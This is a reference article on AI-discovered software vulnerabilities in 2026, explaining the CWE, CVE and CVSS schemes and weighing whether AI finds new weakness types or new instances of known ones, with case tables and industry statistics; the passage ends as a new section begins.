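# AI-discovered zero-days and the Common Weakness Enumeration: new kinds of weakness or new instances of known ones

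## Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and the CWE list

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. Researchers label security flaws with entries from the list so that other programmers can learn which mistakes to avoid. During 2026 AI systems have found a very large number of these flaws. Many are zero-days, meaning that the software's maker did not know about them when the AI found them. After disclosure a flaw becomes an n-day, and attackers can still use it against systems that lack the fix. People disagree about whether the flaws AI finds come from kinds of mistake missing from the list or from familiar kinds in new places, partly because they disagree about what counts as a "kind".

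### A flaw and the mistake behind it

Suppose a builder hangs every front door on a street with the hinge pins on the outside, and a burglar can knock out the pins at number 12 and lift the door away. The door at number 12 has a vulnerability, a specific flaw that somebody can exploit. Putting hinge pins on the outside is a weakness, a kind of mistake that can recur on any door but does no harm on a door behind a locked gate. Rehanging the door at number 12 removes one vulnerability, while retraining the builder deals with the weakness.

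MITRE, the non-profit corporation that runs the CWE list, defines a vulnerability in its *CWE Glossary* as a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It defines a weakness as a condition that could, "under certain circumstances", contribute to vulnerabilities. Alec Summers, who leads both CVE and CWE at MITRE, told Help Net Security in *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that the industry talks about vulnerabilities by default, while CWE focuses on what made the bad outcome possible.

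A CWE label therefore names the mistake that caused a vulnerability, not the harm that results. "Remote code execution", where an attacker runs code on someone else's machine over a network, is a harm that many different mistakes can lead to. Choosing the CWE entry that matches the mistake is called root-cause mapping.

### Who keeps the records

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lists individual vulnerabilities. It began in 1999 as a MITRE research project. Until then, each security product had its own names for the same flaws. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), the first year produced 321 records, each with a number, a short description and a reference. A modern record can also include a severity score, the affected versions and a CWE label. MITRE assigned almost all the numbers itself until 2016, when the programme began to hand the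 work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may issue records for products within their scope. Many are software makers, such as Microsoft. There were 24 CNAs in 2016 and 408, in 40 countries, by September 2024.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors both CVE and CWE. MITRE manages CWE, which turned twenty in September 2026, through a federally funded institute that it operates. CVE is much larger than CWE, because one CWE entry can label thousands of CVE records. GCVE's *CWE-121*, a page in a European vulnerability database, links 5,701 vulnerabilities to the entry for stack-based buffer overflows.

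A third scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of a single vulnerability from 0 to 10. It is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. *Security Bulletin 15 July 2026* (2026), from Singapore's cyber emergency response team, SingCERT, uses the standard bands of low (up to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10). Because each score covers one vulnerability, CVSS is harder to apply when an attacker combines several in an exploit chain.

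Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used to try to examine every CVE record after it was published and add a severity score, a list of affected products and a CWE label. They had been falling behind since early 2024, even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to cover every record (NIST, 2026). Its analysts now prioritise three groups: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (the KEV catalogue), flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where a CNA had already supplied one.

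For many new vulnerabilities, the label and the score come from the CNA, often the company that wrote the flawed software, and the NVD does not routinely check them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) argues that CNAs are the best judges of root cause because they are closest to the product, though their labels contain errors too.

### From Pillar to Variant

MITRE sorts weaknesses into four levels of abstraction: Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. The levels differ roughly in how many of five things an entry specifies: the behaviour that goes wrong, the resource it affects, a property of that resource, the technology and the programming language. A Pillar is a theme that can't usefully be made more abstract. A Class typically specifies one or two of the five, a Base two or three, and a Variant three to five.

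For example, one branch of the tree starts with the Pillar in MITRE's *CWE-664*, "Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime". It covers any failure to manage something that a program creates, uses and then releases, such as memory, a file or a network connection. The Class below it, CWE-118, covers mistakes in accessing anything with numbered positions. MITRE's *CWE-119*, also a Class, narrows the resource to a memory buffer, a block of memory that a program sets aside for data, and covers both reading and writing outside its boundary.

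At the next level down, Base, MITRE's *CWE-787*, "Out-of-bounds Write", covers writes but not reads. Its simplest example is a program that reserves room for three identification numbers and then stores four, so the fourth goes into memory that belongs to something else. At the bottom of the branch, the Variant CWE-121 specifies that the buffer is on the stack, the region of memory where a running function keeps its local variables. The stack usually also holds the address to which the function will return, so an attacker who controls the overflowing data may be able to overwrite that address and make the program run other code.

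MITRE discourages labelling real vulnerabilities CWE-664 or CWE-119 because more specific entries exist beneath them. Base and Variant labels are preferred because they give developers something to look for and prevent. Even a Base label such as CWE-787 can be chosen too hastily. MITRE allowed it without qualification in version 4.19 of the list, but under the later guidance in GCVE's *CWE-787*, it is allowed "with review" and the analyst should consider what led to the bad write.

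Another of MITRE's examples for CWE-787 shows why. A program calls a function to get the size of a buffer. The function hits an error and returns −1. The program doesn't check for this (CWE-252) and passes a negative number as the length of data to copy (CWE-805). The copying routine treats all lengths as non-negative, so it reads the number as an enormous positive one (CWE-195). It then copies far more data than the buffer can hold (CWE-787). Any of these four labels would be defensible for the vulnerability. MITRE calls a sequence like this, where one weakness creates the conditions for the next, a chain. This reference uses "CWE chain" for a sequence inside a single vulnerability and "exploit chain" for an attack that uses several vulnerabilities.

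The tree is also less regular than its four levels suggest. CWE-664 has direct children at the Class, Base and Variant levels, and MITRE acknowledges in a maintenance note that the entry and its children need more work, partly because only some of the children follow stages in a resource's life. Whether a flaw counts as a new type therefore depends on the level chosen. Almost any memory error, however strange, will fit under CWE-664, but Variants are narrow enough that a flaw might fit none of them.

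### Views, groupings and the size of the list

Besides weaknesses, CWE has entries called views and groupings. A view is a selection of entries for a particular purpose, such as a flat list of the weaknesses that can appear in C programs or the research tree that contains the branch above. A grouping collects entries that share a characteristic. MITRE called groupings "categories" until version 5.0 and changed the word because people kept confusing categories with Classes.

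CWE categories and views may not be used to label a vulnerability, because neither names a mistake. MITRE marks *SFP Secondary Cluster*, a category for faulty pointer use, as "prohibited" for this purpose, since assigning a flaw to it would record the flaw's group but not what the programmer did wrong. According to the mapping note for views, which CVE Find reproduces, views are not weaknesses and so cannot describe a root cause.

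Views can still distort the statistics. NVD analysts typically pick their labels from a simplified view of only 130 weaknesses. Until 2025, MITRE also converted every label to that view before compiling its annual Top 25 ranking. It replaced each label outside the view with its nearest ancestor in the view, or discarded the label if it had none. A rare weakness type could therefore be counted as a common one, which is a reason for care when comparing types over long periods.

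According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of the CWE list, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses among 1,477 entries. Most of the others are views, groupings and retired entries. This version added 16 weaknesses, after an April release that added none. MITRE admits new entries through submission and expert review, so the list would grow slowly regardless of what AI systems found.

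### Five families

Researchers refer to broad families of weaknesses more often than to numbered CWE entries, and five families recur in the debate about AI. These families are loosely defined and are not a fifth level of the CWE hierarchy.

*Memory corruption* happens when a program writes to memory it should not touch, for instance past the end of a buffer or into a block it has already released. MITRE advises against using "buffer overflow" as a label because some people mean only writes past the end of a buffer, while others mean any read or write outside its boundaries. It also notes that "memory safety" has no formal definition. Two counts of "memory bugs" may therefore cover different entries.

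*Injection* occurs when a program mixes untrusted text into a command and another component executes that text as an instruction. In SQL injection, the best-known case, the program inserts a user's input into a database query without properly checking it for dangerous characters, and the database server executes any SQL the attacker included.

*Access-control flaws* let people do things they have no right to do. The flaw may be in authentication, which establishes who someone is, or in authorization, which determines what that person may access.

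*Logic flaws* arise when code runs as written but its rules are wrong for the purpose, as when a shop's software refunds the same order twice. MITRE discourages the usual phrase, "business logic", and notes that recognising these flaws takes domain knowledge because the code produces no clear error.

*Cryptographic misuse* means using a sound method incorrectly, for example by generating a secret key from predictable numbers or not checking a digital signature. The term does not cover breaking the mathematics of the method.

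MITRE's Top 25 for 2025 gives a rough idea of which weaknesses were common before the surge of 2026. It drew on 39,080 CVE records from the year to June 2025 and scored each weakness type by multiplying its frequency by its average CVSS score, with both scaled to a common range. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the ranking. Cross-site scripting, an injection flaw that runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser, came first and SQL injection second. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended, came third. Missing authorization was fourth and out-of-bounds write fifth.

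### How tools find flaws

Automated bug-hunting is decades old. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and saves any input that makes it crash. Better fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. Developers often build the program with extra checks that force a crash at the first illegal memory access, because a small corruption can otherwise go unnoticed. Because fuzzing relies on crashes, it is very good at finding memory corruption but rather poor at finding most other bugs, such as a website flaw that shows one customer another customer's invoice without crashing.

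Static analysis examines code without running it. The tool applies rules, and a typical rule tracks data through the program and raises a warning if text from a user can reach a database query unchecked. This works well for finding injection flaws. But the tool can find only what somebody has written a rule for, and it usually flags a lot of harmless code that a person must then sort through.

A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, compile a program, run it and read the output. To search for flaws, it repeatedly reads some of the code, forms a hypothesis and tests it. The hypothesis might be that the program never checks a length received from the network against the size of the buffer. The agent builds an input to test this and runs the program. If nothing happens, it revises the hypothesis or moves on to other code. If the flaw is real, it writes a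 report, ideally with the input that triggers the flaw, so that the software's maker can reproduce it.

An agent can search for flaws without relying on a crash or a ready-made rule. It can read the documentation, work out what a user should be allowed to do, and test whether the program permits more. In principle, it can therefore find access-control and logic flaws. How many such flaws agents find in practice has to be measured, and comparing agents with older tools is complicated because an agent can also run a fuzzer or a static analyser as one step in its search.

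### More than 100,000 disclosures

Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite reporting by The Register that public disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The exact date depends on whose count is used. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*.

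Vulnerability submissions were rising well before this year. NIST says they grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, though the published counts for those years, 18,364 and 48,150, look more like growth to 2.6 times the 2020 level, a rise of about 162 per cent. The annual total grew by about 30,000 over those five years, and by mid-November the 2026 total was already about 50,000 higher than the 2025 total. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to AI-assisted searching.

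These are counts of records, and a record does not always correspond to one flaw. GCVE shows that CVE-2026-20269, which Cisco published in August 2026, covers multiple vulnerabilities that the company found internally and filed together under CWE-664, a Pillar that MITRE discourages as a label. Records like this make the total too low and give very little information about the mistakes involved. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board reaffirmed in September that each separately identifiable vulnerability should have its own number, and began making this a requirement.

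There are four main views of what the surge consists of. The most conservative is that AI finds new instances of known weaknesses in code that nobody had searched so thoroughly. Another is that the weakness types are familiar but AI changes the mix by finding more of the kinds that older tools tended to miss. A bolder view is that AI exposes weaknesses that no CWE entry yet describes. Finally, some researchers think the type of any single flaw matters less than the ability of AI systems to combine several modest flaws into one serious attack.

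## The view that AI finds new instances of known weaknesses

The most conservative view of the 2026 surge is that AI is finding new instances of known kinds of mistake. For decades, programmers have written code that writes past the ends of buffers or lacks permission checks. Many of these mistakes survived because human reviewers run out of time and older tools miss some of them. AI agents can search far more code for the same money, and they find mistakes that the reviewers and older tools missed. If this view is right, the surge is mostly a backlog of old mistakes, and CWE already has an entry for nearly all of them.

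Anyone can test the claim by comparing the mistake behind each flaw with the entries in the CWE list. The match should be at Base or Variant level, because a match to a Pillar is too broad to prove much.

### Twelve flaws and the mistakes behind them

The most famous flaws found by AI are known for how long people overlooked them, but a flaw's age alone doesn't show what kind of mistake caused it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first shared with about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library for processing video and audio. When Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue for Anthropic's finds early in the programme, neither flaw had a CVE record, according to daily.dev's summary of reporting by The Register. Neither therefore had a CWE label in the catalogue.

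Two public lists are more useful here. AISLE, a company whose system searches for flaws autonomously, describes many of the flaws it has found and counts 231 CVE records across 57 projects. Anthropic (2026) runs a dashboard that gives a short title for each flaw found by Claude whose disclosure period has ended. The table below takes nine flaws from these lists and adds three, in PHP and Java, that the security company Calif reported in 2026.

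The CWE entries in the last column are based on the descriptions of the flaws and are not official labels. A year in the second column is the release year of the earliest affected version, and a dash means the description gives no starting point. OpenSSL, GnuTLS, wolfSSL and NSS are libraries that encrypt network connections.

| Product and record | Present since | Finder | Mistake | Closest CWE entry |
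|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, CVE-2026-109618 | Decades ago | Calif, OpenAI, Wiz | Treats half-prepared data as valid after memory runs out | CWE-908, use of uninitialized resource |
| PHP, CVE-2026-109619 | Decades ago | Calif, OpenAI, Wiz | Uses memory that belonged to an earlier request | CWE-416, use after free |
| Java (OpenJDK), CVE-2026-114938 | — | Calif, with OpenAI's Codex | Writes 64 bytes into a buffer that may hold only 50 | CWE-805, buffer access with incorrect length value |
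| OpenSSL, CVE-2025-69418 | 2018 | AISLE | Leaves the last few bytes of some messages unencrypted | CWE-325, missing cryptographic step |
| Erlang/OTP (programming platform), CVE-2026-21620 | 2014 | AISLE | Lets a file request reach outside the permitted folder | CWE-23, relative path traversal |
| PostgreSQL (database), CVE-2026-6638 | 2023 | AISLE | Lets one user's text run as a command with another account's rights | CWE-89, SQL injection |
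| Zulip (team chat), CVE-2026-24050 | 2022 | AISLE | Lets a group or channel name carry a script into another user's browser | CWE-79, cross-site scripting |
| GnuTLS, CVE-2026-3832 | — | AISLE | Can accept a server certificate that its issuer has revoked | CWE-299, improper check for certificate revocation |
| OpenEMR (medical records), CVE-2026-33934 | — | AISLE | Shows any staff member's signature to any logged-in patient | CWE-862, missing authorization |
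| FreeBSD (operating system), CVE-2026-4747 | — | Anthropic, with Claude | Overflows a buffer on the stack while validating a remote request | CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow |
| NSS, CVE-2026-6772 | — | Anthropic, with Claude | Reserves room for 22 items when there can be 23 | CWE-193, off-by-one error |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5479 | — | Anthropic, with Claude | Decrypts a message without checking the tag that shows nobody altered it | CWE-354, improper validation of integrity check value |

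All twelve flaws have a reasonable match among CWE entries, and eleven of the matches are Base or Variant entries. The exception is the OpenEMR flaw, which matches CWE-862, a Class entry. It would also fit CWE-639, a Base entry for users who reach other people's records by changing an identifier. The NSS flaw closely resembles MITRE's simplest example of an out-of-bounds write.

These mistakes also appear in recent code. Version 16 of PostgreSQL introduced its flaw in 2023, more than twenty years after warnings about SQL injection began.

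Some of the labels are debatable. In the OpenSSL case, a fast encryption routine processed the full 16-byte blocks of a message but didn't move its position forward afterwards. The code that handles leftover bytes then processed the start of the message again and left the end unencrypted. CWE-325 describes the missing encryption. An analyst who traced the cause one step further back would label the position error instead, which is no more unusual than the missing encryption.

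A more serious problem is that a table built from short, clear descriptions will lean towards known types of weakness, because familiar mistakes already have names and are easy to describe in a line. The twelve cases show that a wide range of important vulnerabilities found by AI fit the existing list, but they can't show that all of them do.

### The memory limit in PHP

PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, sets a memory limit for each request and abandons any request that exceeds it. This is safe only if everything that later code will rely on is in a usable state at that moment.

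According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached the limit at a particular moment could leave partly initialised internal data behind. PHP later treated this data as valid and corrupted its own memory. In one common server configuration, an attacker without a password could use this to run code on the server before any of the website's own code started.

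CWE-908 covers the use of a resource that a program has not finished initializing. The step before it also has an entry, CWE-460, for failing to clean up properly when an error interrupts the program. The vulnerability is therefore a CWE chain in which the interrupted work leaves data incomplete, and later code uses that data as if it were complete and corrupts memory. The companion flaw, CVE-2026-109619, also begins with a badly timed fatal error. PHP keeps a reference to memory from a previous request, and a later request uses that memory after PHP has released it. The foundation calls this a use-after-free.

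The two new PHP flaws were also in a familiar place. Calif's *php2shell* traces the story back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser published the first remotely exploitable flaw involving PHP's memory limit but judged the exploit too dangerous to release. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) lists PHP versions 5 to 8 as affected by the new flaws, and version 5 also dates from 2004.

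Twenty years later, a PHP developer came close to finding the flaw without AI. While fixing an issue from the security firm Quarkslab's 2024 audit of PHP, the developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem. The security team suspected it might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it. The team drafted several fixes, disagreed about their side effects and let the work stall.

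On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline after the disclosure in October.

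Older tools probably missed both flaws because of the timing of the error. A fuzzer varies a program's input, but these flaws also require PHP to reach its memory limit at one particular moment among many. The damage may then appear elsewhere. For the use-after-free, it appears in a different request, so a fuzzer that restarts PHP for every input would never detect it.

This case supports the conservative view rather strongly. The kind of mistake was old, a similar flaw had been public since 2004, and people had already seen signs of this particular one. The AI-assisted researchers added proof that an attacker could use it, which took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", according to Wiz, quoted in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). That is a real contribution, but it shows how to exploit a known kind of mistake rather than revealing a new kind.

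### The Base64 decoder in Java

Java normally checks every access to a buffer, so code written in Java can't write past the end of one. But OpenJDK, which runs Java programs, also contains hand-written processor instructions for speed, and Java's checks don't apply to them. One set of these instructions decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that, on one kind of malformed input, the decoder miscalculates a length and writes 64 bytes into a buffer that may hold as few as 50. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is next to the buffer. This usually crashes the program, but Calif showed that an attacker could sometimes take control of the server. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif scored the severity at 9.2 out of 10, while Oracle, which maintains Java, scored it at 8.1.

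CWE-805 fits well because it covers any operation that accesses memory outside a buffer because it uses the wrong length. The result is an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787. The same pair appears in MITRE's example of a CWE chain.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed this flaw. The fast instructions run only on processors with the AVX-512 feature, so tests on other machines never run them. The compiler generally adds the memory checks that developers use when fuzzing, but it doesn't add them to hand-written instructions. The decoder does reject the malformed input, but only after the memory error has occurred, so a test that looks only for the rejection would pass.

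Quang Luong of Calif found the flaw in about an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for under $200 in computing costs. A human specialist in processor instructions could presumably have found it too, but few were spending time on a Base64 decoder. On the conservative view, the change in 2026 was that searching for flaws became cheaper.

### Bug classes on Anthropic's dashboard

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at a larger set, such as Anthropic's dashboard, one of the largest public records of AI-found flaws. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. Coopersmith (2026) noted in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that the figures were then 1,596 vulnerabilities, 281 projects and 97 patches. Anthropic lowered the total by removing a batch of duplicates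 between October and November.

The dashboard gives no totals by type, and it shows a flaw's "bug class" only when the disclosure period ends. The following totals come from counting the 95 published CVE records by hand.

| Bug class on the dashboard | CVE records |
|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 45 |
| Use after free | 15 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 |
| Authenticity not verified | 4 |
| Query injection | 3 |
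| Authentication bypass | 3 |
| Certificate validation | 3 |
| Integer error, path traversal, weak cryptography, broken authorization | 2 each |
| Eight other named classes | 1 each |
| "Other" | 1 |

Sixty-five of the 95 records are memory errors of three well-known types. The only record under "other" is titled "Stack-buffer-overflow in libreoffice", which is also a long-known kind of weakness.

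These numbers need some care because the published records are a small fraction of what Anthropic has reported, and 37 of them come from three projects (wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice). All three are written mainly in C or C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer, so one would expect memory errors to make up a large share of what any competent search finds. A few finds also have two CVE records each.

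The classes are Anthropic's, not CWE's. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) warns that a flaw's class can change between updates, for instance when the company revises its list of classes. Nearly any flaw will fit into a short list of broad classes, even if it has an unusual feature that the class name doesn't mention, so the titles are better evidence. Most describe mistakes that a security textbook from 2010 would cover, such as a wrong counter, a length that nobody checked, or an object that the program frees twice.

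### How the search shapes what it finds

One objection to this view is that if people tell an AI system to look for known kinds of mistake, it will return those kinds, and the results will reflect the instructions more than the software.

Calif's own work is a good example. Before the memory-limit discovery, its researchers looked for flaws in a PHP function that rebuilds stored data and had a long history of memory corruption. Calif's *MAD Bugs* explains that they gave Claude about 20 old advisories about the function and distilled these into a list of bug classes for it to look for. Claude then searched a current version of PHP and found a 21-year-old flaw. The method was effective, but it is unsurprising that the flaw resembled the old ones, since Claude was looking for the same classes of bug.

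The need for confirmation further filters which flaws are accepted. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 6,009. A memory error is relatively easy to confirm, because a memory checker stops the program and reports the exact line. Many titles on the dashboard, such as "Heap-buffer-overflow in cliprdr_main.c:547", look like these reports, and one names one of the checker's own source files. A flaw in a product's rules triggers no such report, and a strange new kind of flaw might need a long argument before anyone accepted it.

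Agents with broader instructions would be a better test. Calif compared its hunt for the Java flaw to "looking for copper" and finding gold, which suggests that Luong's audit was not aimed at that flaw. AISLE's list is more informative because it includes both memory errors and flaws that a system working only from a short list of such errors would not have found. One is a comparison in wolfSSL whose timing could leak information about a secret value. Another is a bug in the chat program Mattermost that let people keep reading previews of private messages after losing access to the channel.

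The broader search still found flaws of known types, though the fit is looser. The wolfSSL flaw matches CWE-208, a Base entry for observable timing differences. The Mattermost flaw fits under CWE-863, incorrect authorization, but that is a broader Class entry and isn't specific to cached previews. When a flaw depends on one product's rules, the closest entry is often a general one. The conservative view is weakest for these flaws, because calling them a "known type" means only that someone had access they shouldn't have had.

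Even with open-ended instructions, what a language model notices in new code depends partly on the years of vulnerability reports in its training data. Human researchers are also influenced by what they have read, so this is a poor reason to think that AI is *less* able than people to notice something new. But it does mean that different AI systems may miss the same flaws. VulnCheck found a case in which AISLE had discovered and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it, and Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day. These overlaps might mean that the flaws were the ones most worth finding, or that the searchers look for similar things.

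The objection limits the view but does not refute it. The large majority of documented AI discoveries so far are "familiar mistakes in new places". There is much less support for the claim that the weaknesses still undiscovered are also familiar, because nobody has yet searched in a way that would reliably reveal unfamiliar ones.

### Removing a whole weakness type

If most AI-found flaws are familiar mistakes, defenders already know a good deal about how to prevent them. Alec Summers of MITRE told Help Net Security in April 2026 that when one underlying issue keeps producing vulnerabilities, treating each as a separate event eventually costs more than dealing with the cause. Removing the cause also prevents future vulnerabilities, which means fewer alerts and patches later. Summers was not talking specifically about AI-found flaws, but his argument gets stronger as searching for flaws gets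 cheaper. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by November, so fixing them one at a time is not keeping up.

The OpenEMR flaw shows the problem with fixing only a single instance of a weakness. One function in the program saves a staff member's signature and another displays it. Developers had discovered that the function that saves signatures lacked a permission check, and they added one. They didn't add the check to the function that displays signatures, and AISLE's system found the omission. The developers would probably have found it themselves if they had looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the program.

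The most thorough remedy for memory errors is a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, which prevents a program from writing outside a buffer or using memory after releasing it. Almost all of the 65 memory errors among Anthropic's published CVE records were in C or C++ programs, so using a memory-safe language could have prevented most of the vulnerabilities on the list.

Using memory-safe languages would not have prevented all of these flaws. PHP and Java are already memory-safe for the people who write websites and servers in them, and the PHP and Java flaws were in the lower-level code underneath. Anthropic's list also includes a use-after-free in a Rust file of Suricata, a network monitoring program, and an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust to run virtual machines. Rust lets programmers take over some of the safety checks in sections marked "unsafe", and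 Rust programs often exchange data with C code. A memory-safe language makes the dangerous part of a program much smaller, but that part still needs careful review.

Fixing a root cause can also be hard. PHP's developers knew about the memory-limit problem for about two years before they fixed it. Some possible fixes would have broken existing software, some would have created new ways to crash a server, and others needed changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. Summers acknowledges that the teams who respond to attacks can't do this work alone, because it needs engineering time that only management can provide. Summers suggests starting with the patterns that are most common or most harmful in an organisation's own software.

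The weaknesses in the other 30 records on Anthropic's list need different remedies. Developers can prevent most SQL injection by sending user input to the database separately from the command, and they can reduce missing permission checks by routing every request through one shared check that refuses access by default. Changing the programming language does little to prevent either. Anthropic's dashboard includes a published advisory for a command injection flaw in Gitoxide, a version-control tool written in Rust.

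## The view that AI changes the mix of weaknesses found

On this view, AI finds known types of weakness in different proportions than before, so data from earlier years mislead defenders. Suppose memory errors rose from a fifth of all disclosures to half. Every flaw would still fit an existing CWE entry, but a company that had planned around the old proportions would be preparing for the wrong mix of problems.

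The mix of weaknesses matters because different weaknesses need different remedies. A company can often reduce the risk from an injection flaw before a patch arrives by using a web application firewall, which blocks requests that contain suspicious commands. Verma (2026) points out in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* that no firewall rule will stop a use-after-free in nginx, a widely used web server. Somebody has to fix the source code, test the fix and install it everywhere. A company guided by MITRE's 2025 ranking, in which cross-site scripting and SQL injection take the top two places, would favour the firewall.

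### Securin's comparison

Verma works for Securin, a company that sells vulnerability management. On 29 July 2026 Securin published a comparison of three sets of CVE records: 186 flaws publicly credited to an AI system, 1,654 flaws from 2026 with a public exploit, and all 40,323 flaws published in 2026 by then. Verma reasons that if AI were only doing the work of human researchers faster, the AI-found flaws should have roughly the same mix of labels as the other two sets.

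They had a very different mix. The article gives two conflicting sets of percentages, one in its summary and one in its main text.

| Share of CWE labels | AI-found flaws | Flaws with a public exploit | All 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption (summary) | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption (main text) | 57.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Injection (summary) | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Injection (main text) | 3.8% | 24.3% | 20.1% |

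The article's opening claim, that memory corruption is six times as common among the flaws AI finds as among flaws with public exploits, fits only the main-text figures. The summary figures give a ratio of about five. This conflict makes the exact percentages unreliable, but both sets of figures show a large gap in the same direction. If the 186 flaws were a random sample, chance could move the memory-corruption share by about seven percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain a gap of more than thirty.

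Securin also scored how similar the sets were overall, with 1 presumably meaning an identical mix. The AI-found flaws scored 0.22 against the flaws with public exploits, which scored 0.85 against all the flaws of 2026. The 0.22 overstates how unusual the AI-found flaws are, because memory corruption makes up an unusually small share of the flaws with public exploits. It is over-represented among the AI-found flaws by a factor of five compared with that set, but by 2.7 compared with all the flaws of 2026.

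Many companies decide which new flaws to patch first partly by how often attackers have used similar flaws before. Verma argues that this method would give most AI-found flaws a low priority, because memory corruption is rare among public exploits. Verma calls this a "prioritization trap", since the AI-found flaws in the sample had public exploits more often than average.

Securin has a commercial interest in persuading customers that their usual ranking methods have stopped working. Errors in the CWE labels also affect its percentages. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, found that only about half of the NVD's labels exactly matched the code, though many of the rest were defensible. Labelling errors could put a few vulnerabilities in the wrong family, but they are unlikely to have misclassified injection as memory corruption on this scale.

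Memory corruption makes up a larger share of AI's finds than of disclosures in general. This is rather surprising, since fuzzers were already good at finding memory corruption and agents do not depend on crashes to find bugs.

### Google's figures on harm and risk

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* made a similar comparison, but sorted flaws by the harm they allow, not by the mistake behind them. It divided the year's flaws into those that AI had probably found and all the others. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the main results for January to August. The risk ratings are Google's own, not CVSS scores.

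| | Likely AI-found | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium risk (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

According to Greig, the researchers concluded that AI is changing the "types and typical risk profiles" of the flaws people find. The risk ratings support the narrower claim that AI's finds include far fewer low-risk flaws and far more medium-risk ones than other finds do. The share rated above medium is about the same in both groups.

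Half the AI-found flaws allow remote code execution, but few rate above medium, probably because of how Google defines high risk. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in the group, told Greig that a high-risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on security, presents no major obstacle to attackers, and can usually be exploited reliably and on a wide scale. A flaw that lets an attacker run code only on an unusual configuration would presumably get a lower rating.

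These figures give little information about weakness types, because different mistakes can lead to remote code execution. Google's example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent from Hacktron AI found on its own. It is a command injection flaw, which belongs to a family that is scarce in Securin's sample. A rise in remote code execution could therefore come from more memory corruption, more command injection or both.

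Changes in the yearly totals are even harder to attribute to AI. High-risk disclosures rose 167 per cent, from 131 in January to 350 in August, while all disclosures rose 113 per cent. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google attributed the high-risk increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors publishing many flaws at once. Greig adds that a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of this year's disclosures. One vendor clearing its backlog can shift the national statistics, however the flaws were found.

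Google said the difference between the flaws AI found and the rest probably arises largely because researchers point autonomous agents at critical infrastructure rather than scanning software broadly. If that is right, the percentages reflect the researchers' priorities at least as much as the agents' abilities. Google also cautioned that public data omit some of the flaws AI discovered.

### A crash as proof

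AI's results include memory corruption partly because a memory checker can confirm such errors automatically, so neither the agent nor its owner has to argue that the flaw is real.

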